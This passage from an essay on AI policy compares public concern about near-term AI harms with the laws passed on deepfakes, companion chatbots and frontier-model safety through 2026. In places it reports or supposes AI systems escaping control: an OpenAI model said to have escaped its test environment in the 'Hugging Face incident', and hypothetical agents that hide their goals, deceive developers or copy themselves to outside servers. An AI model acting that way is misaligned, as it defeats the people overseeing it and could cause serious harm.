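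The post also claims that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years despite more warnings about extinction. It cites the Seismic Foundation for this, but Trippenbach and Scala, who work there, describe concern as steady at around 60%. The case for starting with everyday harms is stronger without that claim, because the case depends on what moves people to act, not on how many are worried.

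Some people who fear extinction have reached the same conclusion. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about it, told Transformer that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that people who protest about jobs or surveillance may believe in the larger danger too.

### The case for naming extinction

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. It asked them to sign a statement acknowledging that AI poses a risk of extinction. People warned the group that wording this strong would never win support. About one in three of the lawmakers it briefed signed, according to *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*.

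Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says the people who advised ControlAI to focus on "current issues" were wrong. By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and had 112 supporters. Some supporters signed without a briefing, so dividing one number by the other would exaggerate the effect of the briefings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that emails from the public won five to ten of the supporters.

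ControlAI's explanation is that most politicians have never had anyone explain the danger to them. A direct approach also lets everyone know what they are supporting. A politician who has signed a statement about extinction can't easily claim that an age limit on chatbots has dealt with the problem.

These results don't contradict the message tests. A politician in a private briefing has time to ask questions, while someone in a MaxDiff survey sees a sentence or two beside three other messages. The lawmakers had also agreed to a meeting, and many didn't need to worry about re-election, since 35% of the first 140 briefings were with members of the unelected House of Lords, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Even *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises ControlAI's work and objects only to leading with extinction when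 addressing the public.

### Could public support produce the wrong laws?

Suppose a campaign about children leads to a law that requires chatbots to check users' ages and bans romantic conversations with minors. An AI company could obey this law and still give unrestricted access to its data centres to an agent that hides its goals. A law requiring outside experts to test models before release would be more useful, because the experts could look for deception as well as harm to children. But it might not cover a system that the company used internally and never released.

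Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could achieve only parental controls or symbolic bans, which might even calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with catastrophic risks. They argue that campaigners must deliberately present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader oversight.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that campaigners could keep control of the message. Supporters who join because of jobs, inequality or dislike of technology companies would want laws about those things, and politicians could satisfy them without making advanced AI any safer. Large movements also need simple, fixed demands, but useful safety rules change as the technology does. Campaigners couldn't check whether a policy was working, as road safety campaigners do by counting deaths, because nobody can observe a fall in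 the risk of extinction.

Leicht doesn't want a mass movement about extinction either. He fears that an organised campaign would make genuine public support look manufactured. He argues that 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws partly because opposition to the ban seemed to come from ordinary people. He prefers separate groups with narrow aims, such as artists campaigning on copyright, which could help with particular laws without claiming to speak for AI safety as a whole.

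McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the result. If people worried about extinction stay out of politics, their concerns will be left out. The disagreement is partly about which failure is more likely: a popular movement that forgets about loss of control, or a small group of experts whom politicians can safely ignore.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition of people who oppose the concentration of power and wealth for different reasons. *UK Compass* offers some support for this. Describing regulation as a way to rein in technology billionaires was the only message it tested that appealed to both Green and Reform UK voters, who are at opposite ends of British politics. But people who share an opponent may not want the same things. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes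 that striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who study future AI have little in common.

Participants in Engagious's first round of focus groups supported all six policies tested, including the kill switch and government safety tests, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This suggests that campaigners may not need to persuade everyone to worry about catastrophe, and could talk mainly about jobs and children while asking for laws that also guard against loss of control. But voters who support a kill switch without fearing that AI will escape may not mind much if lawmakers drop the switch from the final bill.

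## Which AI risks have lawmakers acted on so far?

By December 2026, American states and the European Union had laws against both near-term harms and catastrophic risks from AI. There are far more laws on near-term harms, and the strictest of these forbid particular acts, such as publishing a sexual deepfake of a real person. The American laws on catastrophic risk apply to a few companies and mostly require them to publish and follow a safety plan. But near-term harms didn't always come first, since California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risk two weeks before one on companion chatbots.

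Lawmakers usually treat misuse and loss of control together as "catastrophic risks". An Illinois law from July 2026 is typical. It covers mass casualties or property damage to which a model contributes by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A count of laws on catastrophic risk therefore can't separate out the ones that address loss of control.

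### How many state laws address each risk?

American state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 (12%), according to *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, a review by the tracking service MultiState.ai. Sixty-seven of the new laws dealt with deepfakes. Only 28 put duties on private companies, and most of those applied to a single industry or use. Two laws, from California and New York, covered frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time.

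Organizations that track AI laws disagree about what counts as one. An earlier MultiState.ai analysis, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), found 65 deepfake laws and 19 about governments' own use of AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) gives a total of 136 laws at that stage, 26 of which directly regulated AI companies. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 for the whole year. The totals differ by 17%, but deepfake laws make up nearly half of both MultiState.ai counts.

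*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the centre's director, reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. They had also enacted 28 laws on data centres, which the centre counts separately.

| Topic | Period | Laws enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 2025 | 67 of 144 | 47% |
| Governments' own use of AI | 2025 | 19 of 136 | 14% |
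| Companion chatbots | 2025 | 2 of 159 | 1% |
| Companion chatbots | January–June 2026 | 14 of 109 | 13% |
| AI decisions by health insurers | January–June 2026 | At least 6 of 109 | At least 6% |
| Safety of frontier models | 2025 | 2 of 144 | 1% |

The biggest change is in laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Fourteen states passed one in 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Legislators had introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), so about one in seven became law, only slightly higher than the rate for AI bills in general in 2025.

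By July 2026, Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at frontier developers, New York had amended its frontier-model law, and Illinois was about to enact a new one. Even if all three count as separate laws, frontier models still account for less than 3% of the total.

These shares measure how often legislators acted, which is a poor guide to how much they changed. Some of the laws change very little. Utah's AI Policy Act, for example, clarifies that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. A single law that binds every leading developer could also matter more than ten laws that each govern one profession in one state.

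### Laws against near-term harms

The main federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes its two parts. One makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The other requires websites and apps that host users' posts to set up a process for removing such images, and gave them a year to do so.

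California's SB 243 was one of the first two state laws on companion chatbots. Operators must warn users that the chatbot isn't human and have a procedure for conversations about suicide. In September 2026 the state strengthened it with SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after interacting with ChatGPT (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026). By default, chatbots must now limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Operators must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, which no other state requires, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

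The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are. It bans a few, such as social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, reading employees' emotions at work. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire, if companies manage the risks and make sure a person can intervene. The table gives the penalties in the Act as adopted.

| Measure | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
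|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US, May 2025) | Do not publish intimate images without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor | In force; removal duty since May 2026 |
| SB 243 (California, October 2025) | Warn users that a companion chatbot is not human; follow a suicide-prevention protocol | Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since January 2026; strengthened in September 2026; annual reports start in July 2027 |
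| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | Do not sell or use the banned systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Originally due in August 2026; EU agreed to amend the Act in spring 2026 |

Mondaq, a legal news service, describes the prison terms. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The text of SB 243, published by the California Legislature, includes the right to sue.

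The EU's rules for high-risk AI were still changing in 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that spring that negotiators had since reached a political agreement to amend and simplify parts of the AI Act.

American rules on biased decisions have also weakened. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, but it greatly narrowed the law in 2026. Brennen describes "the near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" that year. Narrower employment rules did better. On 30 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which bans employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a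 person corroborate the result and must tell the worker about it. Newsom had vetoed a different version the year before.

The same batch of laws addresses several separate harms. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, nobody may remove the digital watermark that identifies AI-generated material, and bots may not submit public comments to local government meetings. None of these laws stops a company from replacing its workers with AI. Lawmakers have mostly responded to job loss, which tops the largest American survey of worries about AI, with rules about how employers use AI and what they tell their staff.

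### Laws against catastrophic risks

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act that December.

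The EU's rules, which are part of the AI Act, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has this risk. The systemic risks its preamble lists include problems in controlling a model that doesn't follow human intent.

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

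| Measure | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, September 2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, December 2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Amended in March 2026; starts in January 2027 |
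| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |
| Executive order on frontier models (US, June 2026) | None; asks developers to let the government review models 30 days before release | None | Framework due by August 2026 |

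New York's law became much weaker before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was in the bill legislators passed in June 2025. These changes brought the law close to California's, which has no such ban. Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

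Illinois then went further than either state. Its law was the first in the country to make large frontier developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk SLG reports, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. OpenAI endorsed it, although the company had opposed similar bills. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements start a year later.

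The three state laws apply nationwide in practice, because leading developers do business in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. The number of states with such laws therefore understates how widely this kind of regulation applies. If the other 47 states passed their own versions of SB 53, people would gain little extra protection against an AI agent escaping from a Californian data centre.

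The June executive order focuses on cyberattacks, a narrower risk than loss of control. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), it directs officials to build a secret set of tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to qualify. A model that is poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers would presumably not qualify.

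Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". An early draft included a request for access up to 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The final version requires no licence or permit (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The government has sometimes been stricter in practice. Brennen reports that the administration recently restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national-security grounds.

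One of the bills that Newsom signed on 30 September targets catastrophic misuse by regulating companies that sell synthetic genetic material, not AI developers. It requires these companies to verify who their customers are and check what they are ordering. This could stop someone from building a virus that a chatbot helped to design, whichever chatbot they used.

### Which risks came first?

In October 2023, a year and a half before the TAKE IT DOWN Act addressed deepfakes, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Federal policy now appears to have dealt with present harms before catastrophic risks, with the deepfake law in 2025 and a voluntary framework for frontier models in 2026, but only because the earlier order is gone.

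California's SB 53 and SB 243 both took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU AI Act's bans on particular uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for systemic-risk models followed that August, a year before the original date for its rules on most high-risk uses. European companies that build the largest models have therefore had to assess systemic risks for longer than employers have had to meet the Act's rules on hiring software.

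Since then, state legislators have moved faster on near-term harms. In the first half of 2026 they passed seven times as many companion-chatbot laws as in all of 2025, while only Illinois joined California and New York in passing a frontier safety law.

### How strict are the laws?

A ban on an act is stricter than a duty to publish a plan, because a company can choose what goes into its own plan. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a man who posts a sexual deepfake of a colleague commits a crime, whatever the platform's policies. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer can be fined for three things, according to the California Legislature's analysis: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, and failing to follow its own framework.

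California's SB 53 holds developers to the promises in their own frameworks but sets no level of danger at which they must stop. If a company promises never to release a model that can copy itself to outside servers, the state can fine it for releasing one. A rival that made no such promise could release an equally dangerous model without breaking this part of the law, provided it published a framework and described the risks honestly.

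*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, makes a reasonable case for this approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right way to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A ban on models that score above a fixed level on some test could be obsolete within months. Forcing companies to keep their promises also does more good when the promises are strong, and a published framework lets outsiders object when they are weak.

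SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This rule could cover an AI agent that runs in a company's own data centre and is never sold, which a test before public release would miss. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether the assessments were any good.

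Audits can also differ in strictness. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety standards, while California's child-safety auditors will check whether a chatbot operator complies with the law, including limits that legislators set, such as the default of two hours a day.

Fines in the United States follow the same pattern. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion. Under SB 243, anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so 1,000 successful claims at the minimum would cost a company as much as SB 53's maximum fine. An earlier version of SB 1119 allowed penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations. At the higher rate, a violation affecting 10,000 children could have cost $150 million. It would take 150 maximum fines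 under SB 53 to reach that amount.

The European law doesn't follow this pattern. Its maximum fine for developers of systemic-risk models is the same as for companies that break the high-risk rules, or about $600 million for the company with $20 billion in revenue. Only the banned uses carry a heavier penalty. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, not just follow a plan of their own. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the developer for refusing.

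Laws of both kinds have weakened during the political process. New York's fines fell by 90%, Colorado narrowed its discrimination law, and the federal order shrank before it was signed. Child safety is the clearest exception, since California made its chatbot rules much stricter within a year.

### Federal attempts to override state law

In 2025, the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that was part of a budget bill. On 11 December that year, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order set up a task force to sue states and told officials to look into withholding federal broadband money.

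The order listed kinds of state law that the federal government should not override, including laws on child safety and data centres but not frontier safety laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it. The department has since joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law, according to Pillsbury (2026). Laws on near-term harms are therefore not all safe from federal challenge.

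On 4 June 2026, House members from both parties published another proposal, the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. It would also require audits of the leading developers every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. Such a bill could be stricter on catastrophic risk than the state laws it replaced. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it.

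The United States still had no single national AI standard at the end of the year. On 1 December, a technology trade association was calling for one and complaining about inconsistent state rules (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

### Testing institutes and the proposals of autumn 2026

Britain and the United States both have public institutes that test advanced models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with major developers to examine models before release, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. These agreements are voluntary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also relies largely on companies' cooperation. Both institutes can warn a government about a dangerous model but have no power to block it.

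The British and American AI safety institutes began with modest budgets. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute £100 million in 2023, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. This money pays for people who can measure dangerous abilities in AI systems, expertise that governments don't get by requiring companies to publish safety plans. But the American institute has since become a centre whose stated priorities are mostly about misuse, so its work is only partly aimed at loss of control.

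Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026, Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier models, Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing AI systems to the bill, which he wanted to go through committee in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. This is one of the clearest cases of a lawmaker responding to loss of control itself, rather than to weapons or cyberattacks.

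In September, Dario Amodei began that autumn's calls for leading companies to slow down together, which would go much further than any American law in force. SB 53 makes a company follow its own plan but doesn't limit how fast it develops models. Around the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said all of them had made a "morally binding" agreement on AI safety, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. A company that broke a purely moral agreement would face no fine, so it would risk less legally than a Californian employer that let software fire a warehouse worker.

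## Does public concern explain what lawmakers chose?

Public concern probably helped to produce the recent wave of laws on companion chatbots. It is a poor explanation for the laws on frontier models, which passed while few voters saw AI as a priority. Nor is there good evidence that worry about present harms pushed catastrophic risks off the agenda. The argument that it did goes like this:

1. Near-term harms are more salient to people than loss of control.
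2. Politicians respond to issues that are salient to voters.
3. Politicians have limited attention, and legislatures have limited time.
4. Catastrophic risks therefore get less legislation than they otherwise would.

### Do enough voters care about any AI risk?

People asked open questions about AI tend to mention present dangers such as scams and deepfakes. But in the survey that Jain reports, only 6% of American voters put AI among their top two issues, so a legislator who ignored both job loss and extinction would have lost few votes over it.

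However, voters may care about AI but describe their concern as a different issue. A mother horrified by a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide might tell a pollster that her top issue is children's mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered chatbot-linked suicides.

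The laws also don't closely follow the order of people's worries. Job loss tops Anthropic's list of those worries, but deepfakes were the main subject of state AI laws in 2025.

### What people want governments to do

The laws match what people want the government to do somewhat better than they match what people worry about. Anthropic found that 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Of the eight areas it asked about, privacy came first, with 56% wanting more than a minimal government role, followed by child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). Job loss isn't among these three, but people may fear it without expecting a law to stop it.

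This doesn't show that people oppose rules on catastrophic risk. In the same survey, 47% put legal liability among the top three ways to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Independent watchdogs (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%) came next. Liability could apply both to a chatbot that encourages suicide and to an agent that escapes and shuts down a hospital.

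People also prefer safety when they have to give something up for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI policies and asked which they preferred. The policies varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. The preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

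People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in a 2023 American survey, that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. Support was also higher among people who trusted government and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

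Other factors can influence support for AI regulation more than perceived risk does. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Someone who fears AI but thinks the government is already handling the risks may see no need for another law.

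### Do politicians follow public opinion?

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. People compare the policy they have with the policy they want, and they ask for more or less of it:

demand for more = P* − P

P* is the level of policy people want, and P is the current level. If politicians respond, they change policy in proportion to the demand. In its simplest form, leaving out influences such as which party governs, the rule is:

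change in policy = β × (P* − P)

β measures how responsive politicians are to the public, and it is zero if they ignore it. Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 8 out of 10, and the current rules are at 4. If β is 0.25, politicians raise the strictness by 1, to 5, and the demand for stricter rules falls from 4 to 3. Passing many deepfake laws should therefore reduce demand for more of them, unless people start wanting stricter ones.

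The argument about AI assumes that β is larger for salient issues. A 2003 review by the sociologist Paul Burstein, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, supports this. It found that public opinion substantially affects policy, that the effect is stronger when an issue is more salient, and that the effect remains after accounting for the activities of political organisations and elites.

That result may partly depend on which issues researchers study. Pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent, so studies based on polls miss many government decisions. *Democracy's Denominator* started instead with hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across the full set.

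These findings suggest that legislators are fairly free to choose their own approach to AI, because so few voters rank it highly. That makes it less likely that voters have already pushed lawmakers to focus on near-term harms.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the closest direct test for AI. It compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 by members of Congress, from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when the public tweeted one standard deviation more than usual, members of Congress tweeted about AI 22% more. The reverse effect was only about 2%, which suggests that Congress followed the public more than it led.

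But this held only for AI in general and for its role in innovation. For ethical and social problems, a category that included safety, the estimated effect was 13% and could have been due to chance. Yet the share of Congress's AI tweets that were about those problems grew from almost nothing to around half in three years, while the share of the public's AI tweets rose only from about 5% to 8%. Lawmakers' interest in AI's harms seems to have come from something other than public concern.

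The study is limited because it looked at tweets rather than laws, people who tweet with the hashtag "#AI" are not typical voters, and the tweets were posted before ChatGPT came out.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest that lawmakers follow public opinion closely either. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasises innovation and the market, is the least consistent with what people want, including what Americans want. They also found that people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Most legislators belong to that group. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI, says in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening".

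### Vivid victims and disasters that haven't happened

Even if politicians usually ignore opinion on AI, a dramatic event can force them to act. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this can happen. Someone voices alarm about a danger, and news coverage makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely. Other people repeat the alarm, some because they have come to believe it and some because doubting it would look callous. Activists can speed up the process, and eventually legislators face pressure to act regardless of the evidence.

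One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical dump. Alarm about it in the late 1970s helped produce the federal law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such cascades of alarm can do good, but they proposed giving civil servants more protection from public pressure and setting up a scientific database that anyone could check.

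Laws on companion chatbots multiplied in 2026, and they fit this account well. The victims were publicly identified, parents testified, and few politicians would want to argue against protecting children from suicide. The alarm may still have been justified, since a cascade can form around a real danger.

Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies neglect rare catastrophes. He says they can learn to manage familiar problems, such as overfishing, because they see the damage and adjust, but they can't learn that way from a disaster that has never happened and might leave no survivors. He gives three main reasons for the neglect: people can't recall examples, they become numb to mass death, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter anyone from causing a disaster on that scale.

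Wiener's theory explains why legislators might neglect loss of control even if nobody lobbied them. But it predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the AI academics in the German comparison thought loss of control less likely than the public did. The theory also can't easily explain why any legislature passed a frontier safety law before a disaster.

A frightening event could reverse the neglect of loss-of-control risks. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that the availability heuristic can push people to act on a risk when they can recall an example of it, and not to act when they can't. The Hugging Face incident provided an example for loss of control, and a member of Congress soon proposed rules on containing AI systems. But spreading public alarm may have had little to do with the proposal, since most participants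 in Engagious's focus groups had never heard of the incident.

### Does attention to one risk come at the expense of another?

AI bills compete for legislators' limited time with bills on every other subject, so an extra hearing on chatbots could displace one on road building rather than one on frontier models. California's governor signed SB 53 and SB 243 within two weeks of each other, so one law didn't prevent the other. Work on near-term harms might even help with frontier bills, because staff can reuse what they learn about how AI companies operate.

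Congress's record gives the argument more support. Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes in 2025 but has passed no comparable law on frontier models. However, most bills fail in Congress, and the deepfake law was short, popular and cheap, so it is unlikely to have used up the time that Congress would have spent on catastrophic risks.

Some critics say instead that governments have paid too much attention to existential risk. They often point to Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had repeated the warning about extinction in a speech two months earlier. They also cite critics who say that bills like SB 1047 steer American debate from present threats towards speculative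 ones.

People who work on AI policy also commonly worry more about present harms than about losing control of AI. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which questioned experts on European AI governance over successive rounds, several said they were more concerned about near- to mid-term risks than about the "long-term existential risk narrative".

The summit gave most of its programme to extreme risks. Britain's government said existing international and domestic processes were better suited to harms such as bias and misinformation. But two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as tests of powerful models. American legislators have since passed far more laws on near-term harms than on catastrophic risks. If the summit drew attention away from present harms, the effect on legislation was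 small or short-lived.

Bareis and colleagues say that ties between technology billionaires and the Trump administration have moved existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Trump replaced Biden's reporting requirements with a voluntary framework, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Their study reviewed the assumptions behind 81 academic papers on existential risk, so it wasn't designed to measure what governments did.

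### Other explanations for the same laws

**Industry lobbying.** Technology companies have good access to lawmakers. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and stricter approaches were sometimes described at the hearings as unworkable or even anti-American. Trippenbach and colleagues add that the industry has set up political funds to help elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI.

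Lobbying probably explains how strict the laws are better than which risks they cover. Companies have reasons to resist costly rules whatever the risk, and both New York's frontier law and Colorado's discrimination law became weaker. A deepfake law mostly punishes the person who posts the image, so AI companies have less reason to fight it. They may also accept a frontier law that mainly requires them to publish plans they already have. Hearings show whom legislators listened to, but not whether the witnesses changed any votes.

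**Competition with China.** A politician who fears that China will overtake the United States has a reason to avoid slowing American developers, but no reason to tolerate deepfake pornography. This fits federal policy well. The fear also seems to come more from politicians than from voters. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets about rivalry with China grew from almost zero to about a quarter, with no sign that members were following the public. But this fear doesn't explain what California, New York and Illinois chose, unless state legislators feel less responsible for national security than members of Congress do.

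A law against sexual deepfakes is easier to draft than one against loss of control, because lawmakers can name the forbidden act, the victim and the culprit. For loss of control, they have to define a failure that hasn't yet happened on a large scale, decide which models are dangerous enough to cover, and choose precautions that nobody is sure will work. Requiring companies to publish a plan avoids most of those decisions.

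Ease of drafting may be the best single explanation of what lawmakers chose, because it also accounts for why they treated some near-term harms differently from others. Job loss worries more people than deepfakes do, but an employer who replaces a worker with software has usually done nothing illegal, and few politicians want to forbid it. Discrimination by an algorithm is hard to prove, and broad laws against it have struggled. Ease of drafting can't by itself explain the jump in chatbot laws in 2026. Those laws hadn't become easier to write, although by then other states could copy California's.

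Experts and insiders influenced AI policy. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, then convened a group of academics to advise on frontier models, and their recommendations helped shape SB 53. In Europe, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models.

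Experts can therefore get catastrophic risks onto the agenda when voters aren't demanding it. Low public attention may even make this easier, because a technical bill attracts less opposition when few people are watching. The Illinois bill met almost no opposition. But low attention may also keep laws on frontier models weak, since legislators have little to lose by softening them.

Legislators could also pass laws that match public opinion without responding to it, because they share the public's worries. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in American towns and counties. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) over the coming decades. Stricter privacy rules were favoured by 80%, and 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

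Officials' support for regulating AI also grew at about the same time as public awareness of AI. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, support rose from 56% to 74% among all officials surveyed and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Officials may have heard from anxious constituents or tried the chatbot themselves. These were local politicians, so their answers are only a rough guide to the views of the people who write state and federal laws.

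### Can laws about present harms prevent a catastrophe?

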